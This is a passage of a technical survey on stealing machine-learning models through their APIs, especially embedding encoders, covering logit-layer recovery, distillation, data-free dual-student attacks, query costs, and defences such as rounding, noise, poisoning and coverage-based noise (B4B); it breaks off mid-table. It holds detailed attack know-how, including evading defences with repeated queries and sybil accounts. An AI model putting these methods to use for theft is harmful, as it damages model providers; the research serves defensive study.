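The vocabulary is much larger than the model's width, h. A model might have 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand hidden numbers, so its logit vectors can vary in only h independent directions. With two hidden numbers and three tokens, for instance, every logit vector lies on the same plane in three-dimensional space. An attacker who collects more than h logit vectors can learn h by counting the independent directions. The same calculation recovers W up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. Queries can't fully determine that matrix, because a change in the earlier layers could cancel its effect and leave the outputs the same.

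Carlini and colleagues found that OpenAI's *ada* model had a width of 1,024 and recovered the layer for $4 in queries. For *babbage*, the width was 2,048 and the cost was $12. OpenAI confirmed the results. The researchers estimated that the same attack on two versions of *gpt-3.5-turbo* would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but they recovered only the widths, to keep the weights secure. No API returned full logits, so they reconstructed them using options for adjusting and inspecting token probabilities. OpenAI and Google have since restricted those options.

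This attack is much more exact than distillation but much less useful. A last layer can't do anything without the layers before it, so someone who wants a working model would clearly do better with Tamber and colleagues' student. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to the earlier layers, because those are not linear. They leave open whether the attack is any more dangerous than distillation, which every API already allows.

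The arithmetic could apply to embedding models too. If an encoder's last step is a linear layer that maps a short vector to a longer one, as in Tamber and colleagues' student models, its outputs span only as many dimensions as the short vector has, or one more if the layer adds a constant. A customer could work out the hidden width from the output vectors alone. None of these experiments tested this on an embedding API.

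### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has applied direct extraction to new kinds of target. *Graph foundation models* are large models trained on networks of linked items, and *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) copies their encoders with an MSE loss, in one version using synthetic graphs. These encoders share a space of vectors with a text encoder that is usually public, so a student that matches the target's vectors closely enough can use the same text encoder to classify new graphs without further training. The same should be true of a copy of any encoder that places several kinds of input in one space. For image encoders, *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) improved the accuracy of existing attacks by up to 24.63% against providers that distort their vectors.

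Other recent attacks on embedding systems identify the model or recover its input text rather than copy the model. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) identify which known embedding model a search system uses, without seeing any vectors. The attacker runs the same query through each candidate model over the same public documents and rules out every candidate that retrieves a different set from the search system's. If the remaining candidate is free to download, the attacker doesn't need to steal it. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) studies inversion, the recovery of the original text from its vector, which threatens the customer's privacy rather than the provider's model.

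The 2024 experiment by Tamber and colleagues is therefore still the most direct evidence here on the theft of commercial text encoders. Its OpenAI half is still current, since *text-embedding-3-large* remains the company's top embedding model.

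## Whether dual students could steal an embedding model

At least one data-free attack on encoders exists, but it trains only one student. DaES, the method in *Data free encoder stealing attack in self supervised learning*, trains a generator to invent inputs and a student encoder to match the target's embeddings. Like DFME, it estimates gradients from the target's outputs. In tests on several encoders and datasets, it raised accuracy by up to 6.20% over the best earlier attacks, so a generator can help to steal an encoder. No published experiment seems to have replaced the estimated gradient with a second student, so the case for dual students depends on reasoning and on results with classifiers.

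### What carries over

The dual student generator needs only a distance between two outputs, so it can work without classes. The triangle inequality behind it holds whether the outputs have ten numbers or 3,072, so when two student encoders disagree, at least one is wrong about the target's vector. Beetham and colleagues state the inequality for every ℓp norm, which include the ℓ1 distance and ordinary straight-line distance.

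The cosine loss, which worked best for copying text encoders, doesn't satisfy this inequality. Suppose the students' vectors are 60 degrees apart and the target's lies halfway between them. The cosine loss between the students is 0.5, but each student's loss against the target is 0.134, so those two losses add up to 0.268. An attacker could avoid this problem by using straight-line distance for the generator and keeping the cosine loss for the students.

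Errors that both students make are a more serious problem, because the generator can't detect them, and text students probably share more of them than the image students did. A good text student starts from a pretrained model such as BERT, and two students that start from BERT begin with the same weights except in the new final layer. If BERT barely distinguishes two drug names, both students may give them similar embeddings, and nothing would steer the generator towards queries about them. Starting the students from two different pretrained models might help, but this is untested.

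Dual students also provide an exact gradient when the target is an embedding model, but it helps less there. Their clearest advantage over DFME was with hard labels, where forward differences fail. Forward differences still work on the continuous numbers an embedding API returns, so the second student mainly saves queries.

Each vector an embedding API returns also contains more information than a label. Dziedzic and colleagues found that a copy trained on an encoder's vectors did far better on a new task than one trained on labels. But the student also has more to learn, because it has to match every number in the vector. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for dual students.

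### Words are not pixels

An image generator outputs pixel values, and a picture with one slightly brighter pixel is still a valid picture. The attacker can therefore trace the students' disagreement back through each pixel to the generator's weights. A text encoder instead receives a list of tokens and looks up a vector for each one. The attacker can compute how the disagreement would change if the vector for "cat" moved slightly, but the moved vector doesn't match any word, and the API accepts only text. The generator would have to switch to a different token, but a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

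The gradient can still suggest which jump to try. HotFlip, a method for altering text, estimates the effect of replacing token a with token b as

change in loss ≈ (v_b − v_a) · g

where v_a and v_b are the tokens' vectors and g is the gradient at that position. The estimate can be poor, because the two vectors may be far apart. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried to search for useful queries with HotFlip and had limited success. They conclude that searching for inputs near a classifier's decision boundary, as image attacks do, doesn't transfer to text. They mention the HotFlip trial only in a footnote, without figures, so it is weak evidence against the idea.

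An attacker could also work without the gradient. The students run on the attacker's own machine, so the attacker can embed a million candidate sentences without querying the target, then send it only those on which the students disagree most. CaBaGE (Rosenthal et al.) selects generated images in a similar way. With text, this would be query by committee on a pool of sentences, and the attacker wouldn't need to train a generator. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tries this on an embedding API.

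### Copying text models with nonsense

Krishna and colleagues got good copies without any search. They attacked four models that they had built by training BERT further, each on a particular task, and their students also started from BERT. One set of attacks used random words from a Wikipedia vocabulary, and the other used real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs. The target gave one random query, "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", a 76.54% probability of being negative in tone. The table gives accuracy, except for the paragraph task, where it gives the overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

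| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is positive | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a paragraph | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answering yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% |

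Using ten times as many random queries raised the paragraph score from 79.1 to 85.8. The copy that answers yes-or-no questions is weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%. With 50 times as many queries, which cost $516, this copy scored 72.7%.

For the task with two sentences, Krishna and colleagues gave their random queries some structure by replacing three words of the first sentence to make the second. In one version of the experiment, this rule gave 78.13%, while drawing the two sentences independently gave 54.64%. They could devise the rule because they knew what the target was for. An encoder takes one text at a time, so its attacker doesn't need such a rule, but also has less of a hint about which texts matter.

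The student's pretraining matters even more. Krishna and colleagues also trained a smaller network that started with vectors for single words but hadn't learned how words combine. It scored 79.5 on the paragraph task when trained on the target's answers to the real questions, but only 58.9 with Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with random words. Random words seem to be enough only when the student has already been pretrained on English text.

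This makes it plausible that meaningless text could be used to copy part of a text encoder, but Krishna and colleagues didn't test an encoder. An encoder has to represent texts on every subject, whereas a sentiment classifier makes only one distinction. The copies in that study also matched their targets poorly on unusual inputs. On new queries of the same artificial kind as their training data, the paragraph copies scored only 59.2 (Wikipedia) and 50.5 (random words) against the target's answers.

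Another of their experiments suggests that any attack that looks for disagreement may choose poor queries. They trained five versions of the paragraph model that differed only in their random seeds. The average overlap between the models' answers was 90.4 on real questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. Copies trained on the queries where the five agreed most were consistently better than copies trained on the same number of random or low-agreement queries. When differently seeded models disagree, the target's answer is partly an accident of its training, so the student learns little about the task from it.

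A dual student attack looks for inputs on which its two students disagree. They may disagree about a sensible sentence because they haven't learned it yet, or about gibberish, for which the target's vector is arbitrary. The attacker can't tell these cases apart before paying for the answer, so the attack would probably work better on text if it looked for disagreement only among plausible sentences. Krishna and colleagues suggest, as future work, measuring agreement between the copies.

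### Coverage without classes

The best attacks on classifiers use the class labels to keep their queries varied. CaBaGE filters new queries and also has a memory that replays equal numbers of old images from each class. Adding this memory to DisGUIDE gave a statistically significant improvement in four of 13 tests with limited budgets. Adding the filter and the extra generators as well raised that number to ten.

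An encoder has no classes to balance. An attacker could instead cluster the students' vectors and treat each cluster as a class, or penalize the generator when the vectors in a batch lie too close together. Neither method has been tried with dual students on an encoder, and neither would reveal a topic that the generator never covers. An attacker who has seen 99 of a classifier's 100 known classes can tell that one is missing, but if the generator never produces text about tax law, there is no empty cluster to show the gap.

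Some newer attacks start from the class names instead. *StolenLoRA* (2025) describes one on models adapted to a task with LoRA, a small set of added weights. A language model writes varied descriptions for each class name, and Stable Diffusion turns them into pictures to send as queries. A general encoder doesn't come with a list of class names.

The range of inputs is also far wider than in any of the successful experiments. Generators trained from noise have produced good copies of classifiers with up to 100 classes and 32 × 32-pixel images. Many image encoders take 224 × 224-pixel images, which contain 49 times as many values. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Tamber and colleagues note that Cohere's customers also tell the API whether a text is a search query, a document, or material for classification or clustering. A full copy would have to learn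 how the vectors change with that setting.

### Language models as a source of queries

A language model avoids the problem of discrete text because it already writes fluent sentences. The attacker could ask it for texts on many subjects, have both students embed them, and then ask for more texts like the ones on which the students disagreed most. Lion used a similar loop to copy abilities of ChatGPT, but no published test has used such a loop with two student encoders.

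Experiments with images suggest that using a pretrained generator would help a great deal. With 200,000 queries on Tiny ImageNet, Shi and colleagues' copy reached 45.97%, while DisGUIDE reached only 0.65%.

Whether such an attack is data-free depends on the definition. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), an analysis of how researchers evaluate model stealing, finds that they use the term in two ways. The strict meaning rules out real data at every stage, while the looser one rules it out only for training the student, so real data may have been used to build the generator. The paper adopts the looser meaning, under which random words and queries written by a language model would both count as data-free. Wang and Luan also list the work of Krishna and colleagues as data-free, although its better copies used real Wikipedia text.

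An attacker who generates text with a language model trained on public text mostly gets more text like it, and could have downloaded the original instead. The model is more useful for imitating text that isn't public, such as clinical notes, but then the attacker needs to know what such text looks like. Even legitimate developers who use language models to write training queries for embedding models may start from real material. SYNTRA, the system in *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026), reads selected documents, lists what someone might ask about each, and writes search queries from those lists. An attacker without any documents from the field would have to skip the reading step.

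### What the queries would cost

Tamber and colleagues estimated a cost of $88 for 8.7 million texts, or roughly $10 per million texts, and OpenAI still charges the same $0.13 per million tokens. Dual students used 20 million queries on CIFAR-10. At OpenAI's rate, 20 million texts of similar length to Tamber and colleagues' would cost about $200, far less than Rosenthal and colleagues' estimate of up to $100,000 for an image classifier.

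The estimate depends on short texts. At these prices, the average query is about 78 tokens, or a short paragraph. If every query filled the model's limit of 8,192 tokens, 20 million of them would cost about $21,000. Copying the model's behaviour on long documents would therefore cost much more.

For short texts, the query savings that made dual students attractive are worth little. DFME's schedule needs 28 million queries to give the student 20 million training answers. Using a second student to avoid the extra 8 million would save about $80 at OpenAI's price.

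The dual-student method would also add to the cost of training. Tamber and colleagues spent about $198 on 268 hours of computing to train their larger student, which went through the texts 40 times. Training two such students on 20 million texts, with the same number of passes, would take about 1,230 hours and cost about $910. This is a rough extrapolation that leaves out the generator, but computing would probably cost several times as much as the API.

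Price alone wouldn't stop a dual student attack on a text encoder. The attack is unattractive mainly because real text is free, and anyone can download the collection that Tamber and colleagues used. They also note that Cohere has published its embeddings of that collection's passages and of the BEIR test sets, so an attacker could start training a copy of Cohere's model without sending any queries.

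A generator would have to produce queries that teach the student more than additional real text does. Adding real text keeps helping, but by less each time. On searches similar to the training data, the smaller copy of OpenAI's model scored 59.4 with 100,000 texts, 64.9 with 400,000 and 68.6 with 8.7 million. The copies were weaker on other subjects, but an attacker can usually fix that by collecting text on those subjects.

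The disagreement score might still help choose among real texts. It would save little in API fees but could reduce the computing needed. It would matter more if a provider limited how much each customer could send.

### Who would need a data-free attack

The need for a data-free attack is more plausible for encoders of data that aren't on the web, such as medical scans, readings from industrial machines or images from a specialised microscope. On their project page, Truong and colleagues warn owners not to assume that a lack of public data protects a model built for a niche task. Scans and sensor readings are also continuous, so the gradient can pass from the students to the generator as it does for photographs. The dual student method would therefore need the least modification for the targets where real data are hardest to find.

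*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* points out that some fields have fewer public pretrained models than others, and in a narrow field the attacker might have to train both students from random weights. The generator would have to cover a much larger input space than CIFAR-10's, without classes to guide it, and the attacker would have no real scans to check the result against. No published dual student experiment tests these conditions together.

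Real pictures from another source may also be good enough. Liu and colleagues used ImageNet pictures to copy a CIFAR-10 encoder, but both collections contain everyday photographs, and X-rays would be a harder test. When Truong and colleagues tried to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, pictures of house numbers made poor queries.

Many people who want a specialised encoder have data to use it on. A hospital that pays for an encoder of scans has scans, and even a few would probably help it copy the encoder, as 100 real examples helped MAZE. A data-free method would be most useful to outsiders who can query the API but have no suitable inputs, and who want to resell the copy or use it to prepare other attacks. It would be especially useful if the encoder ran on a device they owned, where queries cost nothing.

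The need for data-free stealing is weaker for specialised text. An attacker without access to patients' records can download medical papers and textbooks, or use a language model to imitate the style of clinical notes. It is an open question how well a copy trained on these substitutes would handle real notes.

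## Changing the returned embeddings

Output perturbation means changing the outputs a provider returns so that a copy of its model trained on them performs worse, ideally without harming paying customers. The table shows three ways to change a short embedding.

| Change | Returned vector |
|---|---|
| None | (0.624, −0.308, 0.047, 0.716) |
| Random noise added to each number | (0.631, −0.322, 0.058, 0.709) |
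| Rounding to one decimal | (0.6, −0.3, 0.0, 0.7) |
| Keeping only the two largest entries, ignoring signs | (0.624, 0, 0, 0.716) |

Prediction poisoning also adds something to each number, but the provider calculates the additions so that training on the altered numbers moves the student in the wrong direction. Researchers first tried these methods on classifiers, and nearly all the evidence on data-free attacks still comes from classifiers.

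### Rounding and the missing gradient

DFME and MAZE train their generators by changing an image by a step of 0.001 and measuring how the target's output changes. Suppose the target gives an image a cat probability of 0.7054 and the step raises it to 0.7058. The slope is 0.0004/0.001 = 0.4. If the API rounds to two decimals, it returns 0.71 both times, and the measured slope is 0.

Occasionally a step crosses a rounding boundary. If the probability rises from 0.7048 to 0.7052, the returned value jumps from 0.70 to 0.71, which gives a slope of 10, or 25 times the true one. If the probabilities are spread evenly between the boundaries, this happens about once in 25 tries, so the average over many images is still right. Rounding does make the estimates far noisier. An attacker might compensate with more queries or longer steps, but no experiment here tests how well that works. Truong and colleagues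 recover logits by taking the logarithm of each probability, and rounding interferes with this because it turns a probability of 0.004 into zero, which has no logarithm.

Returning only the top label is the coarsest form of rounding. In tests by Beetham and colleagues, it lowered DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 68.40%. Accuracy may have stayed that high because DFME's loss also contains the student's output, which the attacker can always read in full. The measured slope therefore still shows how to move the student's output away from the target's last label.

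Rounding can spoil gradient estimates made from differences between the target's outputs, but dual students don't use such estimates, so a defence that only blocks them does not stop this attack. Dual students still reached 78.72% accuracy when the target returned only its top label. Nobody seems to have tested milder rounding on them, but it should reduce accuracy less, because rounded probabilities nearly always show which class came first, and the attacker can ignore the rest.

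### Poisoned probabilities

Suppose the target assigns a photograph probabilities of 70.5% cat, 26% fox and 3.5% dog, and the student assigns 50%, 30% and 20%. Training on the target's true probabilities would raise the student's cat probability. If the API returns 45%, 35% and 20% instead, training lowers the student's cat probability from 50% towards 45%, further from the target's 70.5%. A customer who only wants the class still gets the same answer, because "cat" remains the most probable.

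The provider can't see the attacker's student, so it trains a stand-in student and uses that to calculate the changes. It also caps the total change, which is 0.255 + 0.09 + 0.165 = 0.51 in this example. A later variant, gradient redirection, steers the student's updates in a direction the provider picks.

This defence leaves the correct label unchanged, so an attacker can avoid the poisoning by ignoring the probabilities and training only on the label, such as "cat".

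### Defences built against data-free stealing

Some defences change the target model instead of its outputs. Wang, Shen and colleagues, in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training*, proposed MeCo, which retrains the target without assumptions about the attacker's queries. Wang et al. (2024), in *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction*, make large changes to the target's weights on simulated unusual inputs and small ones on its normal training data. They report that both soft-label and hard-label attacks then produce much less accurate copies. Luan et al. (2025), in *Dynamic Neural Fortresses*, report copies up to 12% less accurate than under earlier defences.

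Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, train a replacement model d that the API serves instead of the target T. During training, a simulated student S tries to copy d:

min_d max_S [ L(T, d) − λ L(S, d) ]

The first term keeps d close to the target on the real training pictures. The second rewards d for being hard to copy, and λ sets its weight. The program crops, flips, distorts and recolours the training pictures to imitate an attacker's queries. The provider trains three networks of different designs this way and returns the average of their probabilities.

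Cheng and colleagues then compared seven defences, six of which appear below. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10. DFME received the full probabilities, while DFMS-HL, the attack that uses drawn shapes, received only the top label. Noise, poisoning and redirection could change the probabilities by a total of up to 1.0, out of a possible 2.

| Defence | DFME's copy | DFMS-HL's copy | Honest users |
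|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 84.7% | 94.9% |
| Random noise | 84.3% | 84.0% | 94.0% |
| Prediction poisoning | 78.1% | 84.1% | 94.6% |
| Gradient redirection | 79.3% | 84.3% | 94.7% |
| MeCo | 51.7% | 76.9% | 94.2% |
| Dynamic Neural Fortresses | 53.9% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| MISLEADER | 40.7% | 71.0% | 95.5% |

Poisoning, redirection and noise each provide about 3 points of protection, measured as the gap between 87.4% and the better of the two copies. The better copy is the relevant one because an attacker who receives full probabilities can also run the top-label attack. Under poisoning, the DFME copy loses 9 points, but the top-label copy loses less than one.

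The three defences that retrain the model work better, presumably because they change which label it gives to unusual images. But even against the best of them, the copy still reaches 71.0% accuracy. These attackers also did not try to adapt to the defence, and Cheng and colleagues leave that test for later work.

MISLEADER's mathematical argument supports its defence less than the experiment does. MISLEADER proves that a student's errors on real and generated pictures differ by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart the two collections of pictures are. It suggests that the defence increases this distance and so makes copying harder. But the theorem only gives an upper limit on the difference in error, so that difference could stay small even if the distance grows.

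Nobody seems to have tested these defences on the dual student method itself. The nearest thing is a test on DisGUIDE, the other attack that searches for disagreement between two students. Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, put a filter in front of the target. A separate image model turns each query into a vector v and computes its distance from every class in the training data:

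distance = min_c (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (v − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average vector of class c, and Σ_c describes how widely that class spreads in each direction. If even the nearest class is too far away, the filter flags the query as suspicious. The API returns a random answer to most such queries.

This defence cut the accuracy of DisGUIDE's copy from 94.2% to 24.3% with soft labels and from 87.5% to 27.3% with hard labels. Honest users' accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.8%. An older defence, which returns misleading outputs for every suspicious query, cut the copy's accuracy further, to 13.4% with soft labels and 22.6% with hard labels, but it also lowered honest users' accuracy to 77.2%.

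Using a second student does not protect the attack from false outputs, because both students learn from the same ones. False outputs should therefore harm the dual-student attack much as they harmed DisGUIDE, though this is an inference.

The attacks in this test didn't adapt either. The filter draws a new random number for every query, so an attacker could send each image several times and keep the most common label. If the API randomizes 70% of suspicious answers over ten classes, the true label comes back 37% of the time and each wrong one 7%. Ten or twenty repeats would usually reveal the true label, but would require ten or twenty times as many queries. Gurve and colleagues don't report testing this attack.

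A bigger problem is that the filter depends on queries looking strange. Thesia and Suthar argue that images from a diffusion model look natural enough to pass such filters. They propose tracking how a sequence of queries drifts over time, and report that this cuts their own attack's success rate to 21.6%. Filtering is harder still for an embedding API, because its customers may legitimately send almost anything. Dziedzic and colleagues make this point about image encoders, and it applies just as well to text.

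Retraining would also need changes before it could protect an encoder. MISLEADER uses true labels and class probabilities, and an encoder has neither. Averaging works for probabilities because "cat" is the same class in all three networks, but the fifth number in one encoder's vector is unrelated to the fifth number in another's. Any retrained encoder would return vectors that no longer match those already in customers' databases.

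### Three defences against StolenEncoder

Customers may need any of the numbers in an embedding, which has no top label that the provider could preserve while distorting the rest. A change is therefore a useful defence only if it hurts the thief more than the customer.

Liu and colleagues tested truncation, rounding and poisoning against their attack, StolenEncoder. In the results below, the target is an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 that returns 512 numbers, and the scores are for recognizing traffic signs. Honest users trained and tested their classifiers on the changed vectors, and the attacker also trained the copy on changed vectors.

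| What the API returns | Honest users | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 80.67% | 79.43% |
| 100 largest entries | 78.07% | 78.66% |
| 50 largest entries | 72.57% | 74.48% |
| 10 largest entries | 56.59% | 61.39% |
| Rounded to two decimals | 80.50% | 79.08% |
| Rounded to one decimal | 72.87% | 77.05% |
| Poisoned, change of length up to 3 | 82.43% | 71.12% |
| Poisoned, change of length up to 5 | 80.44% | 72.85% |
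| Poisoned, change of length up to 10 | 66.91% | 57.56% |

Truncation and rounding either do nothing or harm honest users more than the thief. With one decimal, honest users lose almost 8 points and the copy loses about 2, so the thief ends up with a better encoder than the customers have. The same happened with the two other encoders that Liu and colleagues trained, where the copy was almost 9 points ahead. This is probably because rounding errors differ from picture to picture, so the student learns something close to the unrounded values. Its own outputs aren't rounded, while customers always have to work with rounded vectors.

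The effect of rounding to a given number of decimals depends on the encoder. In a vector of length 1 with 3,072 numbers, a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.018. Rounding to one decimal would turn nearly all the entries into zero, while rounding to two would leave a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the original.

Poisoning worked better on this encoder than the paper's overall conclusion suggests. A change of length 3 lowered the copy's score by 8 points and slightly raised the score for honest users. But on the other two encoders, the same change lowered honest users' scores about as much as the copy's, or slightly more. Liu and colleagues also gave the provider an unrealistic advantage by letting it train its stand-in student with exactly the attacker's settings.

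### Random noise on an encoder

Dziedzic and colleagues report that noise lowered the accuracy of a stolen encoder by up to 10% and lowered accuracy for legitimate users by only 1% to 2%. Their appendix shows that this result depends on an odd choice of noise. They queried a CIFAR-10 encoder 9,000 times and added noise with an average of either 10 or 0.

| Spread of the noise | Honest, average 10 | Copy, average 10 | Honest, average 0 | Copy, average 0 |
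|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 67.1% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 65.7% | 56.9% | 63.9% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 67.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 64.0% | 56.9% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| 4 | 62.2% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 63.4% |

Noise that averages zero hurts legitimate users and the attacker about equally. The copy loses roughly 10 points only when the noise averages 10, and this loss hardly changes with the spread. So the damage comes from adding about 10 to every number, not from randomness. An attacker could remove most of this shift by subtracting the average of all the returned vectors. Dziedzic and colleagues say their attacker didn't adapt.

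A constant shift is also much worse for search than for the classifier they tested. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 10 to every number turns them into (10.6, 10.8) and (9.2, 10.6), which have a similarity of 0.998. Every document would look relevant to every query until the customer subtracted the shift, and a thief could subtract it just as easily.

A more selective version harms attackers more than honest users. Many attacks send several altered versions of the same picture, and their vectors lie close together. Dziedzic and colleagues replaced a vector with heavy noise whenever it was too close to one they had already returned to that user. In one test, the copy's accuracy fell from 53.1% to 41.2%, while honest users' accuracy fell from 66.9% to 65.4%. However, StolenEncoder sends each picture only once, so this defence would have little effect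 on it. Recognizing altered versions is also unreliable. One threshold missed 21.3% of pairs made from the same picture and wrongly flagged 15.5% of other pairs.

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* that adds more noise as the range of a user's queries grows. As a baseline, they tested plain noise on a larger encoder trained on ImageNet, with an attacker who sent 50,000 ImageNet pictures.

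| Spread of the noise | Honest, CIFAR-10 | Copy, CIFAR-10 | Honest, clothing | Copy, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 90.41% | 65.2% | 91.22% | 88.5% |
| 0.1 | 90.20% | 64.92% | 91.24% | 88.41% |
| 10 | 65.11% | 36.32% | 65.83% | 74.94% |

Small noise did no harm, but large noise hurt both honest users and the copy. On the clothing task, large noise lowered honest users' scores by 25 points and the copy's by 14, which left the copy well ahead.

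The paper is inconsistent about how much noise makes the embeddings useless. In another passage, Dubiński and colleagues say that accuracy on the downstream tasks falls to the level of guessing at a spread of about 0.5, yet their honest users still score 65.11% at a spread of 10. Perhaps classifiers tolerate noise much better when they are trained on noisy vectors, but the paper doesn't say so. The table has no results between 0.1 and 10, the range where a provider would look for a compromise.

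All these tests use images and classification. None measures how the same changes would affect a customer's search results, which matter more for most text embeddings. The attacks on commercial text encoders also use real text and no gradient estimates, so rounding would interfere with them even less than with dual students. The exception is DaES, the data-free attack on encoders, which estimates gradients from the returned vectors, so rounding or noise might well disrupt it.

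### Why poisoning needs to know the customers

To poison an encoder's answers, a provider has to satisfy two conditions at once: the changed vectors must mislead the student and still work for every customer. With the mean squared error as its loss, the student's training step points along

Jᵀ(r − s)

where s is the student's vector, r is the vector the API returns, and J holds the rate at which s changes with each of the student's parameters. An honest API returns the target's vector t. To reverse the step, the provider has to return a vector on the other side of s.

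If t is (0.6, 0.8) and s is (0.5, 0.7), returning (0.4, 0.6) does this. The change has to be larger than the student's current error, so a small permitted change can't reverse a poor student's progress and can only stop a good student from improving. This follows from the formula, but none of these experiments tests it. The provider also has to estimate s and J with a stand-in student and guess the attacker's loss.

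The second condition is harder. Dziedzic and colleagues express it in terms of the gradient used to train the customer's classifier, which should learn the same thing from the changed vector as from the original. That gradient depends on the customer's labels, which the provider never sees.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and one customer uses the first to sort reviews into positive and negative, while another uses the second to sort them by product. Changing either number harms one of them. A provider with a single known customer could put the poison where it does no harm, but a provider with thousands of unknown customers doesn't know of any direction that is safe to change. Dziedzic and colleagues mention asking customers to declare their task in advance, but each additional task leaves the provider fewer directions it can safely poison.

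Poisoning works on a classifier because the provider knows that most customers want the top class. Even for classifiers, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) conclude that existing methods of perturbing predictions balance protection and usefulness poorly and fail against attackers who adapt.

### Averaging the noise away

If an API adds fresh noise to every answer, an attacker can send the same input several times and average the results. Noise that averages zero partly cancels. With n independent answers and noise of spread σ, the remaining error is

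σ / √n

so four queries halve the error and a hundred reduce it to a tenth.

If noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to each number in a 3,072-number vector of length 1, one noisy answer has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 to the true vector. The average of four answers reaches 0.96, and the average of a hundred reaches 0.998. Tamber and colleagues paid about $88 for the answers they used to copy OpenAI's encoder. Requesting each answer four times would have cost about $350, and a hundred times about $8,800.

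The attacker may not need to repeat queries to average out the noise. A student trained with the mean squared error does best by predicting the average of the answers it sees, and similar inputs have similar true vectors. Training therefore averages the noise over neighbouring inputs without extra queries. This probably explains why noise with an average of zero did so little to the copy in the test by Dziedzic and colleagues. It also suggests that new texts are a better use of the attacker's money than repeats, as Wu and colleagues found for pictures without noise.

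The provider can prevent simple averaging by fixing the noise for each input, for instance by computing it from the input and a secret key. Repeated queries then return the same vector, so the square-root rule no longer applies. Customers also benefit because a document always gets the same embedding. Rounding and truncation are already deterministic.

An attacker can still average out fixed noise by querying near-copies of an input. An extra space or one slightly brighter pixel barely changes the true vector but produces new noise. The provider could prevent this by giving similar inputs similar noise, but the noise would then act as a smooth distortion of the whole space, which a student could learn and reproduce along with everything else. None of these papers tests the two kinds of noise against each other.

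Attackers can also learn to undo a perturbation. BESA, the attack by Ren and colleagues, uses a trained model to restore clean vectors from perturbed ones, which is how it achieved its gain of up to 24.63%. The tests included several defences used together.

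## Limiting what each user can collect

If every user gets the same amount of noise, noise strong enough to spoil a copy also spoils the vectors customers pay for. B4B, the defence by Dubiński and colleagues, adds more noise for users whose queries cover more of the embedding space. A customer who sorts pictures of clothing uses only a small region of that space, while someone copying the whole encoder has to cover most of it.

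### Counting buckets

B4B measures this range with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors usually share one. A simple version picks twelve random directions and records whether a vector points along or against each one. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations of results, and each is a bucket. The API records which buckets an account's embeddings have landed in, and the account's coverage is the fraction of the 4,096 buckets reached so far.

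The number of buckets is a compromise. ImageNet pictures filled all 256 buckets after about 50,000 queries, but when there were 16,384 buckets, they never filled more than 40%. With 4,096 buckets, ImageNet pictures filled 80% after about 100,000 queries, while pictures from three narrow tasks (clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10) filled less than 30% after 50,000.

The coverage c then sets the spread σ of the random noise that the API adds to each number in the vector:

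σ = λ ( exp( ln(α/λ) · c/β ) − 1 )

Here α is the noise the provider wants at coverage β, and a small λ keeps the noise low at lower coverage. Dubiński and colleagues chose α = 1, β = 0.8 and λ = 0.000001, so ln(α/λ) is 13.82. At 60% coverage, c/β is 0.75 and the exponent is 10.36. Its exponential is about 31,600, so σ is about 0.03. At these levels, the noise grows tenfold with every further 13 percentage points of coverage.

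| Coverage | Noise σ | Cosine similarity to the true vector (length 1, 3,072 numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0002 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.006 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The last column shows the effect of these settings on a vector the size of OpenAI's. The vector would be nearly useless at 60% coverage, so a provider has to fit α to the length of its own vectors. Dubiński and colleagues raised α to 1,000 for a second encoder, whose vectors were about a thousand times longer. On the first encoder, σ reaches 0.5 at 76% coverage. They treat 0.5 as the point where embeddings become useless, though that threshold is doubtful.

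B4B tracks coverage separately for each account, so a thief could open several accounts, known as sybil accounts, and keep coverage low on each. To make the embeddings from these accounts hard to combine, B4B gives every account its own version of the embedding space. It may shuffle the numbers in each vector, pad them with constants, or apply a random affine transformation, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a fixed shift. A customer who trains a classifier on the transformed vectors loses little accuracy. With an affine transformation and no noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.24%, compared with 90.41% for the original vectors.

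### What the defence achieved

Dubiński and colleagues tested the whole system on a public ImageNet encoder, with a different affine transformation for each account. The attacker queried the encoder with ImageNet images.

| Who used the API | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest user, no defence | 90.41% | 75.47% |
| Honest user, B4B | 90.24% | 74.96% |
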